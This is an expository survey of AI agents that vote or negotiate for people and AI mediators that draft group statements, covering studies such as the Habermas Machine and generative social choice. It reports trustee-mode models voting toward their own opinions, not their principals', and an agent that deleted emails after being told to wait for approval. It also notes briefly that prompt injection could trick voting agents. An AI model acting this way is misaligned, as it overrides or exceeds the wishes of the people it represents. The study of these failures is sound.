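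The match between the AI voters' result and the human result averaged 69.9% under equal shares and a similar proportional rule, 31.6% higher than under the usual rule. Equal shares tends to fund more projects, which explains part of the advantage, but the match was still 22.8% higher when the researchers compared equal numbers of winners.

Majumdar and colleagues also tested using agents to vote for people who abstain. They identified voters who seemed likely to abstain, because of weak digital skills, little interest in politics or distrust of institutions, and replaced their ballots with AI ones. This did more to restore the original result than using AI for voters chosen regardless of how likely they were to abstain. However, all of these voters had actually voted, which let the researchers check the predictions, and people who really abstain may differ from them.

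In Aarau, only 1,703 of 14,310 eligible people (about 12%) voted, according to *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025). If agents had voted for everyone else, they would have outnumbered the human voters by more than seven to one, and even a small bias in their votes could have decided the result.

When a committee votes repeatedly, an agent can learn from each member's past votes. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (Shah, Abels and colleagues, 2025) simulated a majority group of 14 voters and a minority group of 6, who chose among five options in each of 50 rounds. The voting rules give more weight to people who have lost recently, so that the minority sometimes wins.

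Absence can distort the results of these rules. Under one of them, everyone starts with a weight of 1 and gains 1 each round, and those who approved the winning option then lose some weight. Someone who misses five rounds loses nothing and returns with a weight of 6. The researchers' agents, which are small statistical models rather than language models, estimated how much each voter cared about features such as cost and then voted for absentees. This kept the results about as fair as with full attendance until voters were missing more than half the rounds, which left the agents too few votes to learn from. The test favoured the agents, because the simulated voters made decisions in the way the agents assumed and their preferences never changed.

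### Votes in online organisations

Agents already vote in some decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs). These are online groups that manage shared money or software through votes on a blockchain, a ledger kept jointly by many computers. Members usually have one vote for each token they own. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) cites studies showing that most token holders don't vote and that a few delegates control much of the voting power. *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (2026) describes a network called UOMI, where agents vote for token holders by preset rules. A fixed rule, such as rejecting any spending above a certain amount, is easier to check than a prediction of how someone would vote, but it can't deal with a proposal that nobody expected.

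*DAO-AI* (2025) proposes scoring an AI voter by how often it agrees with the majority, compared with a typical human voter. It counts the majority both by tokens and by people, because the two can differ. If one member with 60 tokens votes Yes and 40 members with one token each vote No, Yes wins by tokens and No wins by headcount. Neither score measures how faithfully an agent represents its principal, since it could agree with every majority and still vote against the principal's wishes.

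*Slaying the Dragon* (2025) warns that owners who trust their agents may stop paying attention, and that outsiders could manipulate even an agent that shares its owner's goals. A cap on agents' share of the votes would limit the damage, but according to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), no current DAO enforces one.

### Delegates and trustees

So far, the goal has been to vote as the principal would. Political theorists call a representative who does this a delegate. A trustee instead votes for what they judge to be in the principal's interest. Edmund Burke defended the trustee's role in 1774, when he told the voters of Bristol that a representative who sacrificed his judgement to their opinion would betray them.

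Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, tested both roles with two models from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. GPT-4o invented 100 Americans with varied backgrounds. As delegates, the models predicted how each person would vote on a policy. As trustees, they estimated how good a Yes and a No would be for that person, from 0 to 100, in each of the next six five-year periods. The researchers then added up the scores, multiplying each period's score by α once for every period that came before it:

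U = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + … + α⁵u₅

If α is 1, the distant future counts as much as the present. Suppose a policy's scores, from the present to the distant future, are 40, 45, 50, 60, 65 and 70 for Yes, and 55, 55, 50, 50, 45 and 45 for No. Yes wins 330 to 300 at α = 1, but No wins about 105 to 89 at α = 0.5, so whoever sets α can decide the vote. The researchers also tried a simpler version with one short-term and one long-term score.

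They compared the votes with each model's default, which is the answer it gave when it had no voter to represent. On contested policies, such as immigration and the minimum wage, trustees that gave weight to the long term moved towards the default. For GPT-4o, the share of votes that matched its default rose from 63% as a delegate to 83% as a trustee. The change was largest for Republicans and people on low incomes:

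| Invented voters | Votes matching the default, as delegate | Votes matching the default, as trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

Mistakes like these don't cancel out, because most of them lean towards the model's own bias. Average support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%, which could turn a close vote into a landslide.

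On five topics where experts largely agree, such as vaccination and the safety of genetically modified food, trustees usually moved towards the experts' view. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to almost 100%. But the models' default opinions already matched the experts' on all five topics, so the trustees moved towards the model's own opinion on both kinds of policy. The experiment therefore can't show whether they reasoned well about each voter's interests. A better test would include issues on which the model's default opinion is wrong.

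Because the voters were invented, there was no way to check whether the delegates had predicted them correctly or whether the trustees' votes would have served them. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues recommend telling users when an agent acts as a trustee. Platforms should do at least this, because a Republican's agent might otherwise vote against their views on most contested issues without their knowing why.

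### Who picks the aggregation rule

Even if agents predict every preference correctly, someone still has to choose how to combine them, and Arrow's theorem shows that no method for combining rankings is free of drawbacks. The choice can matter with only two people. These are their ratings of five options, from 0 to 10, in a case from Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*:

| Option | First person | Second person | Total | Lower rating |
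|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| E | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Picking the option with the highest total rating gives C. Picking the option whose lower rating is highest, to avoid leaving anyone very unhappy, gives D. Multiplying the ratings, which is the Nash product when both reservation values are 0, also gives D. Each rule is reasonable, and the first person has good reason to care which one the group uses.

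In an audit from August 2026, Du tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus on cases like this, using random ratings and real film ratings. When he told the models to apply either the highest-total rule or the lower-rating rule, they chose the correct option in all 1,500 trials. When he let them choose how to combine the ratings, their results differed. These are the shares of cases in which they picked the option with the highest total:

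| Model | Random ratings | Film ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53% | 41% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 81% | 86% |

Nearly all the other choices matched the rule based on the lower rating. Asking the same question a second time changed the outcome in 8% of cases for GPT, 10% for Qwen and 20% for Claude. A platform that lets a language model choose the rule could therefore change a group's decision by switching models or running the request again, even though nobody's preferences had changed.

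When Du's request didn't specify who should choose the rule for combining the ratings, the models recommended one option at least 93% of the time without first asking which rule to use. When it told them to consult the user if reasonable methods disagreed, they did so in all but one of 3,600 responses. The models can evidently detect that the rule matters, but they rarely raise the issue unprompted. Du's cases had only two people and clear numerical ratings, so they provide little evidence of how models would combine a large group's opinions in ordinary language. A designer can avoid the problem by having the group agree on a rule beforehand and an ordinary program apply it.

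### Representatives for shareholders

Shareholder votes could be a practical place to try AI representatives, because many small investors already let someone else vote for them. When people own shares through a mutual fund, the fund's manager usually votes on their behalf. Some managers now let investors choose among several voting policies, but only 2% of eligible investors signed up in a pilot by Vanguard, a large American fund company. Another proposal is to have about 150 randomly chosen investors meet and write guidelines for the fund.

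Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025), in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, propose giving each investor in a fund an agent that learns their views from background information, survey questions and open-ended answers. For each company proposal, the agent estimates the chance that its investor would support it. The fund multiplies each estimate by the investor's share of the fund and adds up the results.

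Suppose three investors own 55%, 25% and 20% of a fund, and their agents estimate a 45%, 90% and 80% chance, respectively, that they would support a proposal. Weighted by ownership, support is 63%, so the fund backs the proposal. Researchers have also suggested that a fund could round each estimate to a Yes or No before weighting it. The largest investor would then count as a No, support would fall to 45%, and the fund would oppose the proposal. The fund must also decide whether to split its votes in proportion to support or cast them all with the majority.

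The researchers have yet to test this idea. They suggest checking the agents against investors' real votes and running pilots with fund managers. They also hope that agents could eventually vote as investors would if they had time to study each proposal, which would bring in the trustee's bias. They call AI representatives "incorruptible", which is too optimistic because prompt injection in the text of a shareholder proposal could trick the agents, as it tricked some shopping agents. It's also unclear who would be legally responsible when an agent misrepresents an investor.

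### How much to tell an agent

People may not tell their agents everything, even when the agent works only for them. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* uses a mathematical model of two people who each send an agent to make a joint decision. Each person has a preferred point on a scale. Their agent starts from a default, its estimate of what people in general want, and moves towards the person's preference as they reveal more. The decision is the average of the two agents' positions. Each person wants a decision close to their preference, but explaining that preference takes effort, and explaining it fully takes infinite effort.

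Suppose Alice and Bob are planning a day out on a scale from −5 (quiet) to 5 (lively), and the agents' default is 0. With the cost formula from the study's simulations, these are the results when each person reveals the amount that suits them best, given what the other does:

| Alice wants | Bob wants | Alice reveals | Bob reveals | Decision with agents | Decision if they attend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
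| 3 | −3 | 89% | 89% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 67% | 67% | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 81% | 0% | 1.2 | 1.5 |

People who disagree reveal more, because each wants to stop the other from pulling the decision away. People who agree reveal less, because each relies on the other's effort, so two people who both want a 3 end up with a 2. In the last row, Bob gains from using agents because his preference matches the model's default, and Alice loses. A model's default therefore favours people who share it, even if the model understands everyone well.

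Averaging their own stated preferences always gives the pair the smallest possible combined distance from what they want. Agents are better overall only if taking part requires enough time and effort. On a scale where a decision one point away from what someone wants is a loss of 1 and a decision two points away is a loss of 4, the burden of taking part would have to exceed about 2.2 per person in the first row and about 2.1 in the second. The model covers only two people and one issue, and the researchers didn't test it on real people. Still, it suggests that making preferences easier to explain, for example through a short spoken interview, would improve decisions even if the model's predictions stayed the same.

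### Is a predicted preference a vote?

One objection to voting agents is that voting involves more than registering a preference. People discuss the issues, hear new arguments and sometimes change their minds, and they take some responsibility for the result. An agent that predicts what someone thinks today skips all of this, and if it works well, the person it represents has less reason to learn about the next issue. Some people also abstain on purpose, and an agent that votes on their behalf misrepresents them whichever side it picks.

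Fulay, Demir and colleagues accept part of this objection. Their agents would add up the views of individual investors, while an assembly lets people hear one another. They therefore suggest using agents alongside assemblies or as a step towards them. They also warn that people who leave decisions to AI may gradually lose the ability to understand and influence those decisions.

They reply that small investors hardly take part now, so an agent could give them more influence. It might even get them more involved by explaining its votes and pointing out the few proposals they care about. Shah, Abels and colleagues add that people often miss votes because of illness or emergencies, so it is unfair to treat their absence as consent.

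The reply is convincing for an investor who faces hundreds of proposals a year and would otherwise ignore them all. It is weaker for an election in which most people vote, because the agent may replace participation instead of adding to it. It is still unclear whether agents make people more or less involved, and the proposed shareholder pilots could help answer this.

Voters have so far shown little enthusiasm for AI politicians, a different idea in which one system represents everybody. Gudiño and colleagues report that an AI candidate for mayor of Tama, a suburb of Tokyo, received 4,013 votes in 2018 and 516 in 2022. A personal agent requires less trust, since the person it represents can still vote directly.

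## Using AI to write a statement a divided group accepts

People can vote only on options that somebody has already written down. If a council asks residents whether to keep cars in the town centre or ban them, a weekend ban can't win, even if most people would prefer it to both. An AI mediator can read everyone's opinions and write the missing option.

### The Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (*Science*, 2024), describe the best-known AI mediator, which they built at Google DeepMind. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people who reason together under ideal conditions will come to agree. A group of about five people spends roughly 15 minutes on each question:

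1. Each member has five minutes to write an opinion in private, for example on whether the UK should lower the voting age to 16. The average length is 65 words.
2. A language model with 70 billion parameters reads all the opinions and writes 16 candidate group statements.
3. A much smaller model predicts how each member would rank the 16 candidates, based on what that member wrote.
4. A program combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system repeats this process to produce several winners for the members to compare.
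5. The members rank these statements themselves, and the same rule picks the group's favourite.
6. Each member writes a private critique of the favourite. The system uses the critiques to write and select new statements, and the members rank those too.
7. The members choose between the favourite from the first round and the favourite from the second.

The Schulze method combines the rankings, as it does in Habermolt. It suits this task because a language model that writes 16 statements may produce several that are nearly the same. Suppose three members of a group want a lower voting age and two don't, and the candidates are three similar statements in favour and one against. If each supporter likes a different version best, the statement against wins a count of first choices, with two votes to one for each of the others. The Schulze method instead compares statements in pairs. Every version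 in favour beats the statement against by three to two, so one of them wins.

Like an agent that votes for an absent person, the smaller model predicts what a person would prefer, and it can make the same mistakes. Here the members rank the finalists themselves, so the main harm from a wrong prediction is that a good candidate statement may never reach them.

The Habermas Machine builds on a 2022 system by Michiel Bakker and co-authors. They trained a language model to write one consensus statement for a small group, using the members' written opinions and their ratings of earlier statements. They also compared ways of combining predicted ratings, from counting everyone equally to considering only the least satisfied person. The Habermas Machine replaced ratings with rankings and added the round of critiques.

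### Tests against human mediators

The *Science* study included 5,734 people in the UK. To compare the system with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. The mediators received training and could earn a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. The other members preferred the system's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. After adjusting for differences between people and questions, the researchers estimated the system's share at 57.5%, plus or minus about 4 points, a small advantage that is unlikely to be due to chance.

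The machine's statements averaged 126 words and the mediators' 105, and length affected people's ratings. Members still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. Another 155 people, who hadn't been in the groups, found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. The article's summary also lists perceived fairness among the machine's advantages, but these readers' ratings didn't differ significantly on how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

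The human mediators were ordinary participants who could not revise their statements after critiques. Professional mediators would probably have been harder to beat. The machine's speed matters more than its narrow win. It wrote each statement in seconds, while the mediators took several minutes.

The critiques improved the statements. In three sets of groups, members preferred the revised favourite to the first favourite 64% to 68% of the time. People may like a text better because they have put more work into it, so Tessler and colleagues ran a separate experiment with 245 people. Everyone wrote critiques and then ranked statements from two versions of the system, only one of which had received the critiques. That version's statements ranked higher.

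The researchers were testing their own system, but they registered their sample sizes and main analyses in advance and published the data. Later studies have tested parts of the idea, but none discussed below repeats the comparison with human mediators.

### Did the groups agree more afterwards?

Before and after each session, members rated how strongly they agreed with positions such as "Taxes are too high". Tessler and colleagues measured a group's agreement as the gap between the percentages of members who agreed and disagreed. If four of five members agree and one disagrees, the gap is 80 − 20 = 60 points.

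The gap between the majority's and the minority's share of the group grew by about 8 points on average. In a group of five, one person moving from the minority to the majority widens the gap by 40 points, so the average change is equivalent to one person switching sides in every five groups. In the first set of groups, the share that agreed unanimously rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

To check whether reading other people's opinions could have this effect without a mediator, the researchers had 372 people rate one another's opinions instead of group statements. Agreement in these groups didn't change, so the mediator's drafts had an effect that the opinions alone did not. But this doesn't show that a mediator works better than a conversation, because the participants didn't talk to one another in this experiment either.

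Views also converged in the rounds where a group preferred the human mediator's statement. This exploratory analysis suggests that much of the effect comes from having a mediator hear each person privately and then draft a text, rather than from the AI itself.

Members reported that their views moved closer to the group's in 30% of rounds and didn't move at all in 60%. But when the researchers asked which text best expressed their current view, members chose the final group statement over their own original opinion two thirds of the time.

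### What happens to minority views

A mediator that seeks the widest support could write only what the majority thinks. To test for this, Tessler and colleagues used a program that converts text into numbers, and placed each opinion and statement on a line from clear disagreement to clear agreement. The first statements gave minority opinions an average weight of 29%, which matched the minority's average share of the group. The weight rose to 36% in the revised statements, so the critiques pulled the text towards the minority. For example, if a group's majority opinions average 1 on this line and its minority opinions average −1, a weight of 29% puts the statement at 0.71 − 0.29 = 0.42, and a weight of 36% moves it to 0.28.

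This measure is rough, since the positions it gave to people's written opinions had a correlation of only 0.64 with the ratings those people gave. Jarrett and colleagues also noticed that the mediator tends to ignore outlying critiques, so someone with an unusual objection may fare worse than these averages suggest.

Members' own views moved towards the majority. In the main experiments, the majority gained supporters in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%. A minority can therefore have more of its arguments included in the final text and still lose supporters.

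AI may represent minority views less well in larger groups. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had language models summarise 1,000 Americans' opinions on each question and asked the participants whether they thought their own view was a minority one. Every model represented minority views less well than other views. However, these summaries did not go through the rounds of critique that helped minorities in the groups of five.

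Speaking through an AI can also be uncomfortable for the people it is meant to help. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment with 96 people in groups where some members had more power than others. When the AI contributed counterarguments of its own, discussions became more balanced and people were more satisfied. When it relayed messages from the dissenting minority, those members took part more but felt less safe and less satisfied.

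### A virtual citizens' assembly

A citizens' assembly is a small group of randomly chosen citizens who discuss a public question and recommend what to do. In April and May 2023, Tessler and colleagues ran an online version with 200 people. The Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that organises assemblies, selected them to match the UK population. Small groups discussed the same nine questions over three weekly one-hour sessions. Agreement within the groups rose, as it had in the earlier experiments.

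Because every group had the same questions, the researchers could also see whether different groups moved in the same direction. They found some evidence of this on five questions:

| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
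| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero carbon emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is strong for the first two and marginal for the other three. Views on Brexit didn't change. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33% to 41%, but the rise could easily be due to chance.

The assembly left out the stage in which experts give evidence, so people changed their minds after reading texts based only on one another's opinions. The better arguments may have won, as supporters of deliberation would hope. But a language model that favoured one side could produce the same pattern, and four of the five changes were in a direction usually associated with the political left.

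### Can the mediator's text steer people?

Tessler and colleagues tested whether groups moved further towards a position when more of the machine's statements leaned that way. They found no significant relationship (p = 0.15) and take this as evidence that the model's bias did not cause the changes. This evidence is fairly weak, because a test of this size could miss a modest effect. The test also measured only which side a statement leaned towards, and a statement in the middle can still present one side's argument better than the other's.

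Other studies show that a short AI text can move opinions. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), 2,004 people saw mock search results on publicly debated topics, some with an AI summary at the top. People who saw a summary reported attitudes and policy preferences closer to its stance than people who saw none did. The effect may be smaller in mediation, because those summaries took a side and a mediator's statement is supposed to reflect the group.

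*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) measured people's opinions on a seven-point scale three times in an experiment where some reflected on an issue with an AI before a group discussion. Before the discussion, opinions had moved by an average of 0.42 points in the AI group, 0.30 in a group that did a static version of the exercise, and 0.24 in a control group. By the end, the three groups had moved by almost the same amount (0.73, 0.76 and 0.79). The AI seems to have brought forward changes that the discussion would have caused anyway. These figures measure how far opinions moved but not in which direction, so they can't rule out that the AI steered people.

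A stricter test would give the mediator a deliberate slant. Researchers could feed the same opinions to two versions of the system, one instructed to favour raising taxes and the other to favour cutting them, and randomly assign groups to each. If the groups reached different positions, the difference would show how much power the mediator's operator has.

### Several statements instead of one

A group that has to act together needs a single text, but a government that wants to know what the public thinks may learn more from several, each accurately describing some people's views. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) developed a method for writing such a set, called a slate. They designed a procedure that is provably fair if a language model answers two kinds of question perfectly, then tested how well a real model answers them.

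In a discriminative query, the model predicts how one person would rate a given statement. In a generative query, the model is given a set of people and a number, r, and must write a statement that makes the r-th highest rating among them as high as possible. A larger r requires broader appeal. If r is 1, the statement only has to delight one person. If r equals the size of the set, the model has to maximize the lowest rating, which favours a lowest common denominator.

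With 100 people and five statements, the procedure matches each statement to 20 people, so any 20 people with a shared view have a claim to a statement. If 20 people would all rate some statement at least 5 on a scale from 0 to 6, the fairness condition requires that at least one of them be matched to a statement they rate 5 or higher. The same must hold for every group of 20 or more, every possible statement and every rating. Fish and colleagues call this condition balanced justified representation. Its protection is limited, since one satisfied member out of 20 is enough. A stricter condition would rule out any case where everyone in such a group prefers the same other statement to the one they were matched to, but it is sometimes impossible to meet.

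The procedure builds the slate one statement at a time. It asks for the statement with the highest possible 20th-highest rating, matches it to the 20 people who would rate it highest, removes them, and repeats with everyone who is left. Suppose that 45 of the 100 people want to ban cars from the town centre completely, 35 want a weekend ban and 20 want no ban:

| Round | People left | Statement | 20th-highest rating | Matched to |
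|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Ban cars to make the streets safer | 6 | 20 who want a full ban |
| 2 | 80 | Ban cars to clean up the air | 6 | 20 who want a full ban |
| 3 | 60 | Ban cars at weekends | 6 | 20 who want a weekend ban |
| 4 | 40 | Don't ban cars | 6 | 20 who want no ban |
| 5 | 20 | Start with weekends, then consider a full ban | 4 | 5 who want a full ban and 15 who want a weekend ban |

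The five people in the last group who want a full ban would prefer one of the first two statements, but there are too few of them to have a claim.

The procedure always meets the condition. To see why, suppose that 20 people would all rate some missing statement at least 5, yet each rates the statement they got below 5. Just before the round in which the first of them was matched, all 20 were still waiting, so the model could have written a statement that 20 people rate at least 5. The procedure takes the best statement available, so everyone it matched in that round, including that first person, must have rated theirs at least 5, which contradicts the assumption.

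A large group's opinions don't all fit into one request to the model. Fish and colleagues prove that requests covering only some of the people can fail badly if preferences have no structure, because the model may keep finding statements that please only the people it was shown. If preferences have some structure, for instance because opinions vary along a few dimensions such as religion and economics, a random sample of people is enough for each request. The sample size doesn't depend on the population size, so in theory the method works for a whole country. But the sample size grows quickly with the number of statements, and going from five to ten multiplies it by at least 16.

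### Trials of the method

Fish and colleagues tested the method in August 2024 by asking 100 Americans about abortion policy. Participants answered questions in their own words and rated five example statements on a scale from 0 to 6. GPT-4o's predictions of these ratings were off by 0.93 points on average. When two real ratings differed, it ordered them correctly 86.7% of the time.

Writing statements was harder for the model, which struggled to find 20 like-minded people to write for. The researchers therefore used a conventional clustering program to group people with similar views, had GPT-4o write a statement for each group, and kept the statement with the best predicted ratings.

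The slate contained three statements clearly in favour of abortion rights, one clearly against, and one that expressed discomfort with abortion but support for legal abortion in cases of special hardship. A new sample of 100 people then rated the statements. The researchers assigned 20 people to each statement so that the average rating was as high as possible, and 84 of the 100 had said that their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally".

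By comparison, when GPT-4o wrote a slate in a single step after reading all 100 people's answers, 78 people rated their statement that highly. Most of the success therefore came from having five statements to choose from and a capable model to write them. The procedure's advantage is clearer in how it treats groups. The researchers looked for groups whose members would all have rated a statement from the other slate higher than any of them rated their own. The largest such group had 5 members for the procedure's slate and 9 for the single-step slate. A group of 20 would have broken the fairness condition.

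*Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) replaced the fixed number of statements with a word limit. If 80 people share 160 words, each controls two, and 30 people with a common view are entitled to 60 words. A view held by nine people in ten gets nine tenths of the space, so a reader can see how common each view is.

They also worked out how the model's mistakes weaken the guarantee. If its predicted ratings can be wrong by 1 point, the guarantee drops by 2 points, and Boehmer and colleagues prove that no procedure can avoid this loss. If every member of a group would rate a missing statement 5, the group can then be sure only that one member rates their own statement at least 3. If the statements the model writes attract only 80% as many supporters as the best possible ones, a group needs 25 people instead of 20 to have a claim.

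They tested their version on three sets of drug reviews and on suggestions from 41 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, for improving their city. It beat four simpler methods every time, with average ratings of 3.4 to 3.9 on a scale from 1 to 6. GPT-4o, not people, gave these ratings. It also wrote the statements and, with different instructions, predicted how people would rate them. Its predictions agreed only weakly with its final ratings, so at least one of the two must have been a poor measure of what people thought.

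### Mapping opinions with Polis

Polis, an online tool that predates these systems, looks for agreement without having AI write anything. Participants post short statements about a policy question and vote on one another's. The software groups people who vote alike and reports which statements represent each group and which have support across groups. In 2015, vTaiwan, a volunteer-run consultation process supported by the government, used Polis to discuss how Taiwan should regulate Uber. People who disagreed about the company agreed on points such as insurance for passengers, and the government drew on the results when it wrote new rules.

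*Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes a vTaiwan workshop on AI regulation in December 2024, where participants voted on five statements before and after discussing them. On whether AI companies should disclose their algorithms and data, 53.1% changed their vote. A consensus index rose only slightly on two other statements, from 0.44 to 0.47 on whether developers should be responsible for harm caused by AI content, and from 0.41 to 0.43 on whether governments should stop AI from reinforcing stereotypes. Many people can change their votes without the group agreeing much more, if they change them in different directions.

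Language models could help Polis summarise thousands of comments. *Agora* (2026) sums up earlier concerns that this would introduce bias, misrepresent people and give too much power to whoever interprets the results. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) accepts using AI to find agreement among positions people have already taken, but warns that using it to generate consensus statements may replace deliberation. It cites a study in which showing people accurate charts of what others thought increased agreement across party lines. AI that only finds existing agreement will miss a compromise nobody has proposed, such as the weekend ban.

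### Agreement on a text is not agreement on a policy

Everyone in a town might endorse the statement "We should improve bus services without placing an unfair burden on taxpayers", then split evenly over a £20 tax to fund the improvements. Members of the groups that used the Habermas Machine moved closer on the underlying positions as well as on the text. But more than 60% of the first set of groups still weren't unanimous afterwards, and no one had to pay for what they endorsed.

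A statement can be useful without settling a policy. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) suggests that a mediator could write "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y", which gives a later vote or negotiation its agenda. This is reasonable as long as nobody presents the text as a decision. After people endorse the statement, a council can check whether their agreement extends to specific proposals by asking them to vote on those proposals, with the costs included.

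### Vague wording can win votes

Suppose five people rate two statements from 1 to 7. A precise one gets 7, 7, 6, 2 and 1, and a vague one gets 5, 5, 5, 5 and 4. The vague statement has the higher total (24 against 23) and the higher lowest rating (4 against 1), but the precise one wins a majority vote because three people prefer it. A mediator that tries to keep everyone fairly happy will therefore tend to favour vague statements. The Habermas Machine uses rankings, which gives some protection against this but leaves the two people who dislike the precise statement worse off.

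Outside readers found the machine's statements more informative than those written by human mediators, so vagueness doesn't seem to have been a serious problem in groups of five. But a statement that must satisfy a thousand people can't be nearly as specific. One option is to find agreement in groups of ten, then among clusters of those groups, and so on, so that people can see what each stage left out.

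The wording of the question also helps. Fish and colleagues asked people how well a statement captured their view, rather than whether they agreed with it. Someone who wants a full ban on cars may agree that "traffic is a serious issue", but wouldn't say that this captures their view. They also filtered out statements that took no position, which the model had sometimes written.

### People don't talk to one another

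People in the Habermas Machine's groups never met. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that private mediation loses non-verbal cues and the chance to build relationships, which can matter when the same people must later carry out what they agreed. Discussion also changes minds. In the experiment on AI-guided reflection, people in the control group shifted their views by 0.70 points during the discussion, about three times as much as before it.

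Private mediation also has advantages. Nobody can dominate the conversation, members can say what they think without worrying how others will react, and the many people who have no time for a meeting can take part. A group can combine the two methods by using the AI's draft to start a meeting, where members can criticize it and argue with one another. None of these studies compared mediation, discussion and a combination of the two on the same questions, so they don't show how much a group loses when its members don't talk to one another.

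### The designer chooses the goal

Using a mediator to find the statement with the widest support assumes that a group ought to agree. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises several criticisms of this assumption. Volpe argues that Habermas himself did not want deliberation organised around reaching consensus. Palomo Hernández argues that the training data, the target and the method of combining preferences each reflect a view of what deliberation is for. He and Oleart also argue that treating political conflict as a technical problem takes the politics out of it. If tenants and landlords disagree about rent control, for example, a statement that both accept may hide a conflict that the tenants would do better to fight out in an election.

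Human mediators and committee chairs also bring assumptions, and theirs are often harder to inspect. The Habermas Machine's rule for combining rankings is public, and a group could replace it with one that gives more weight to dissenters. The rule should at least be fixed beforehand, because a language model that chooses its own rule can give a different answer each time. But publishing the rule doesn't reveal the slant of the model that writes the candidate statements, and members can choose only among those.

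As a safeguard for important decisions, Fish and colleagues suggest having participants vote on statements written by other participants as well as on the machine's slate. If 20 of 100 people preferred one of those statements strongly enough to break the fairness condition, the organisers would reject the slate. This would also limit the damage from prompt injection in participants' opinions. The safeguard takes more of people's time and works only if enough of them write statements good enough to compete with the machine's.

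## Limits, approval and responsibility

The failures described so far do less harm when an agent can commit its principal only within set limits. A good mandate specifies how much the agent may spend or concede, which decisions the principal keeps, when the agent must check back, what it may reveal, and when a commitment becomes binding.

### A mandate for renting an apartment

Suppose Maya has viewed several apartments in an American city and wants her agent to agree terms for one of them. She could pay up to $1,950 a month, and gives the agent these instructions:

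| Matter | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Total monthly cost, including compulsory fees | Agree up to $1,800, ask Maya between $1,800 and $1,950, refuse above that |
| Length | Agree to 12 months, ask about anything else |
| Reserved for Maya | Guarantors, and any term not on this list |
| May reveal | Her job, income and references |
| Must keep private | Her price limits and the date she has to leave her present home |
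| When a deal binds | When the agent signs the full written terms, not when it agrees in conversation |
| Expiry | After 30 days or one signed deal |
| If Maya doesn't answer within a day | Decline |

The agent would treat these offers as follows:

| Offer | Result |
|---|---|
| $1,760 for 12 months | Accepts |
| $1,770 plus $90 in compulsory fees, for 12 months | Asks Maya |
| $1,650 for 24 months | Asks Maya |
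| $1,720 for 12 months, if Maya's father guarantees the rent | Asks Maya |
| $1,740 for 12 months, if the agent says when Maya has to move out | Withholds the date and asks for the same terms without the condition |
| $1,990 for 12 months, with a garden | Refuses |

An agent that checked only the rent would have accepted the second offer, which really costs $1,860. The 24-month lease has the lowest rent but commits Maya to $39,600, compared with $21,120 for the first offer. The last refusal may be a mistake, because Maya might stretch her budget for a garden. A weekly list of refused offers would let her see such refusals and change the limit.

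A program can enforce the price rules, but it can't interpret a lease. A language model has to find the guarantor clause, and may miss it. Sending back every term that isn't on the approved list is therefore safer than trying to list every bad one.

Asking Maya takes time, and another tenant may get the apartment first. The $1,860 offer is $90 a month below the most she would pay, which is worth $1,080 a year to her. Suppose there is also a one in four chance that she would object to something in the deal, in which case signing would lose her $2,000. If the agent signs without asking, she gains 0.75 × 1,080 − 0.25 × 2,000 = $310 on average. If it asks first and she loses one apartment in five by waiting, she gains 0.8 × 0.75 × 1,080 = $648 on average. Signing without asking would be better only if she lost more than about six apartments in ten by waiting.

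Asking for approval too often defeats its purpose, however. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* reports that users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated requests. The company's coding tool therefore has a mode in which the user approves a whole plan beforehand and can still intervene later. A negotiating mandate works in much the same way, but the user approves it before anyone knows what the other side will offer.

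Written instructions to wait for approval are also not enough. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) describes a security researcher at Meta whose agent deleted emails after she had told it to recommend deletions and wait. Maya's agent should be unable to sign an offer above $1,800 until a separate program has received her approval.

### Signed authorisation

Maya's landlord can't tell whether her agent has the power to sign, and Maya may later need to prove what she allowed. Online shops have the same problem because payment systems are designed for a person to press the button. In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) to address this. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* reports Google's claim that more than 60 firms, including Mastercard and PayPal, supported the launch.

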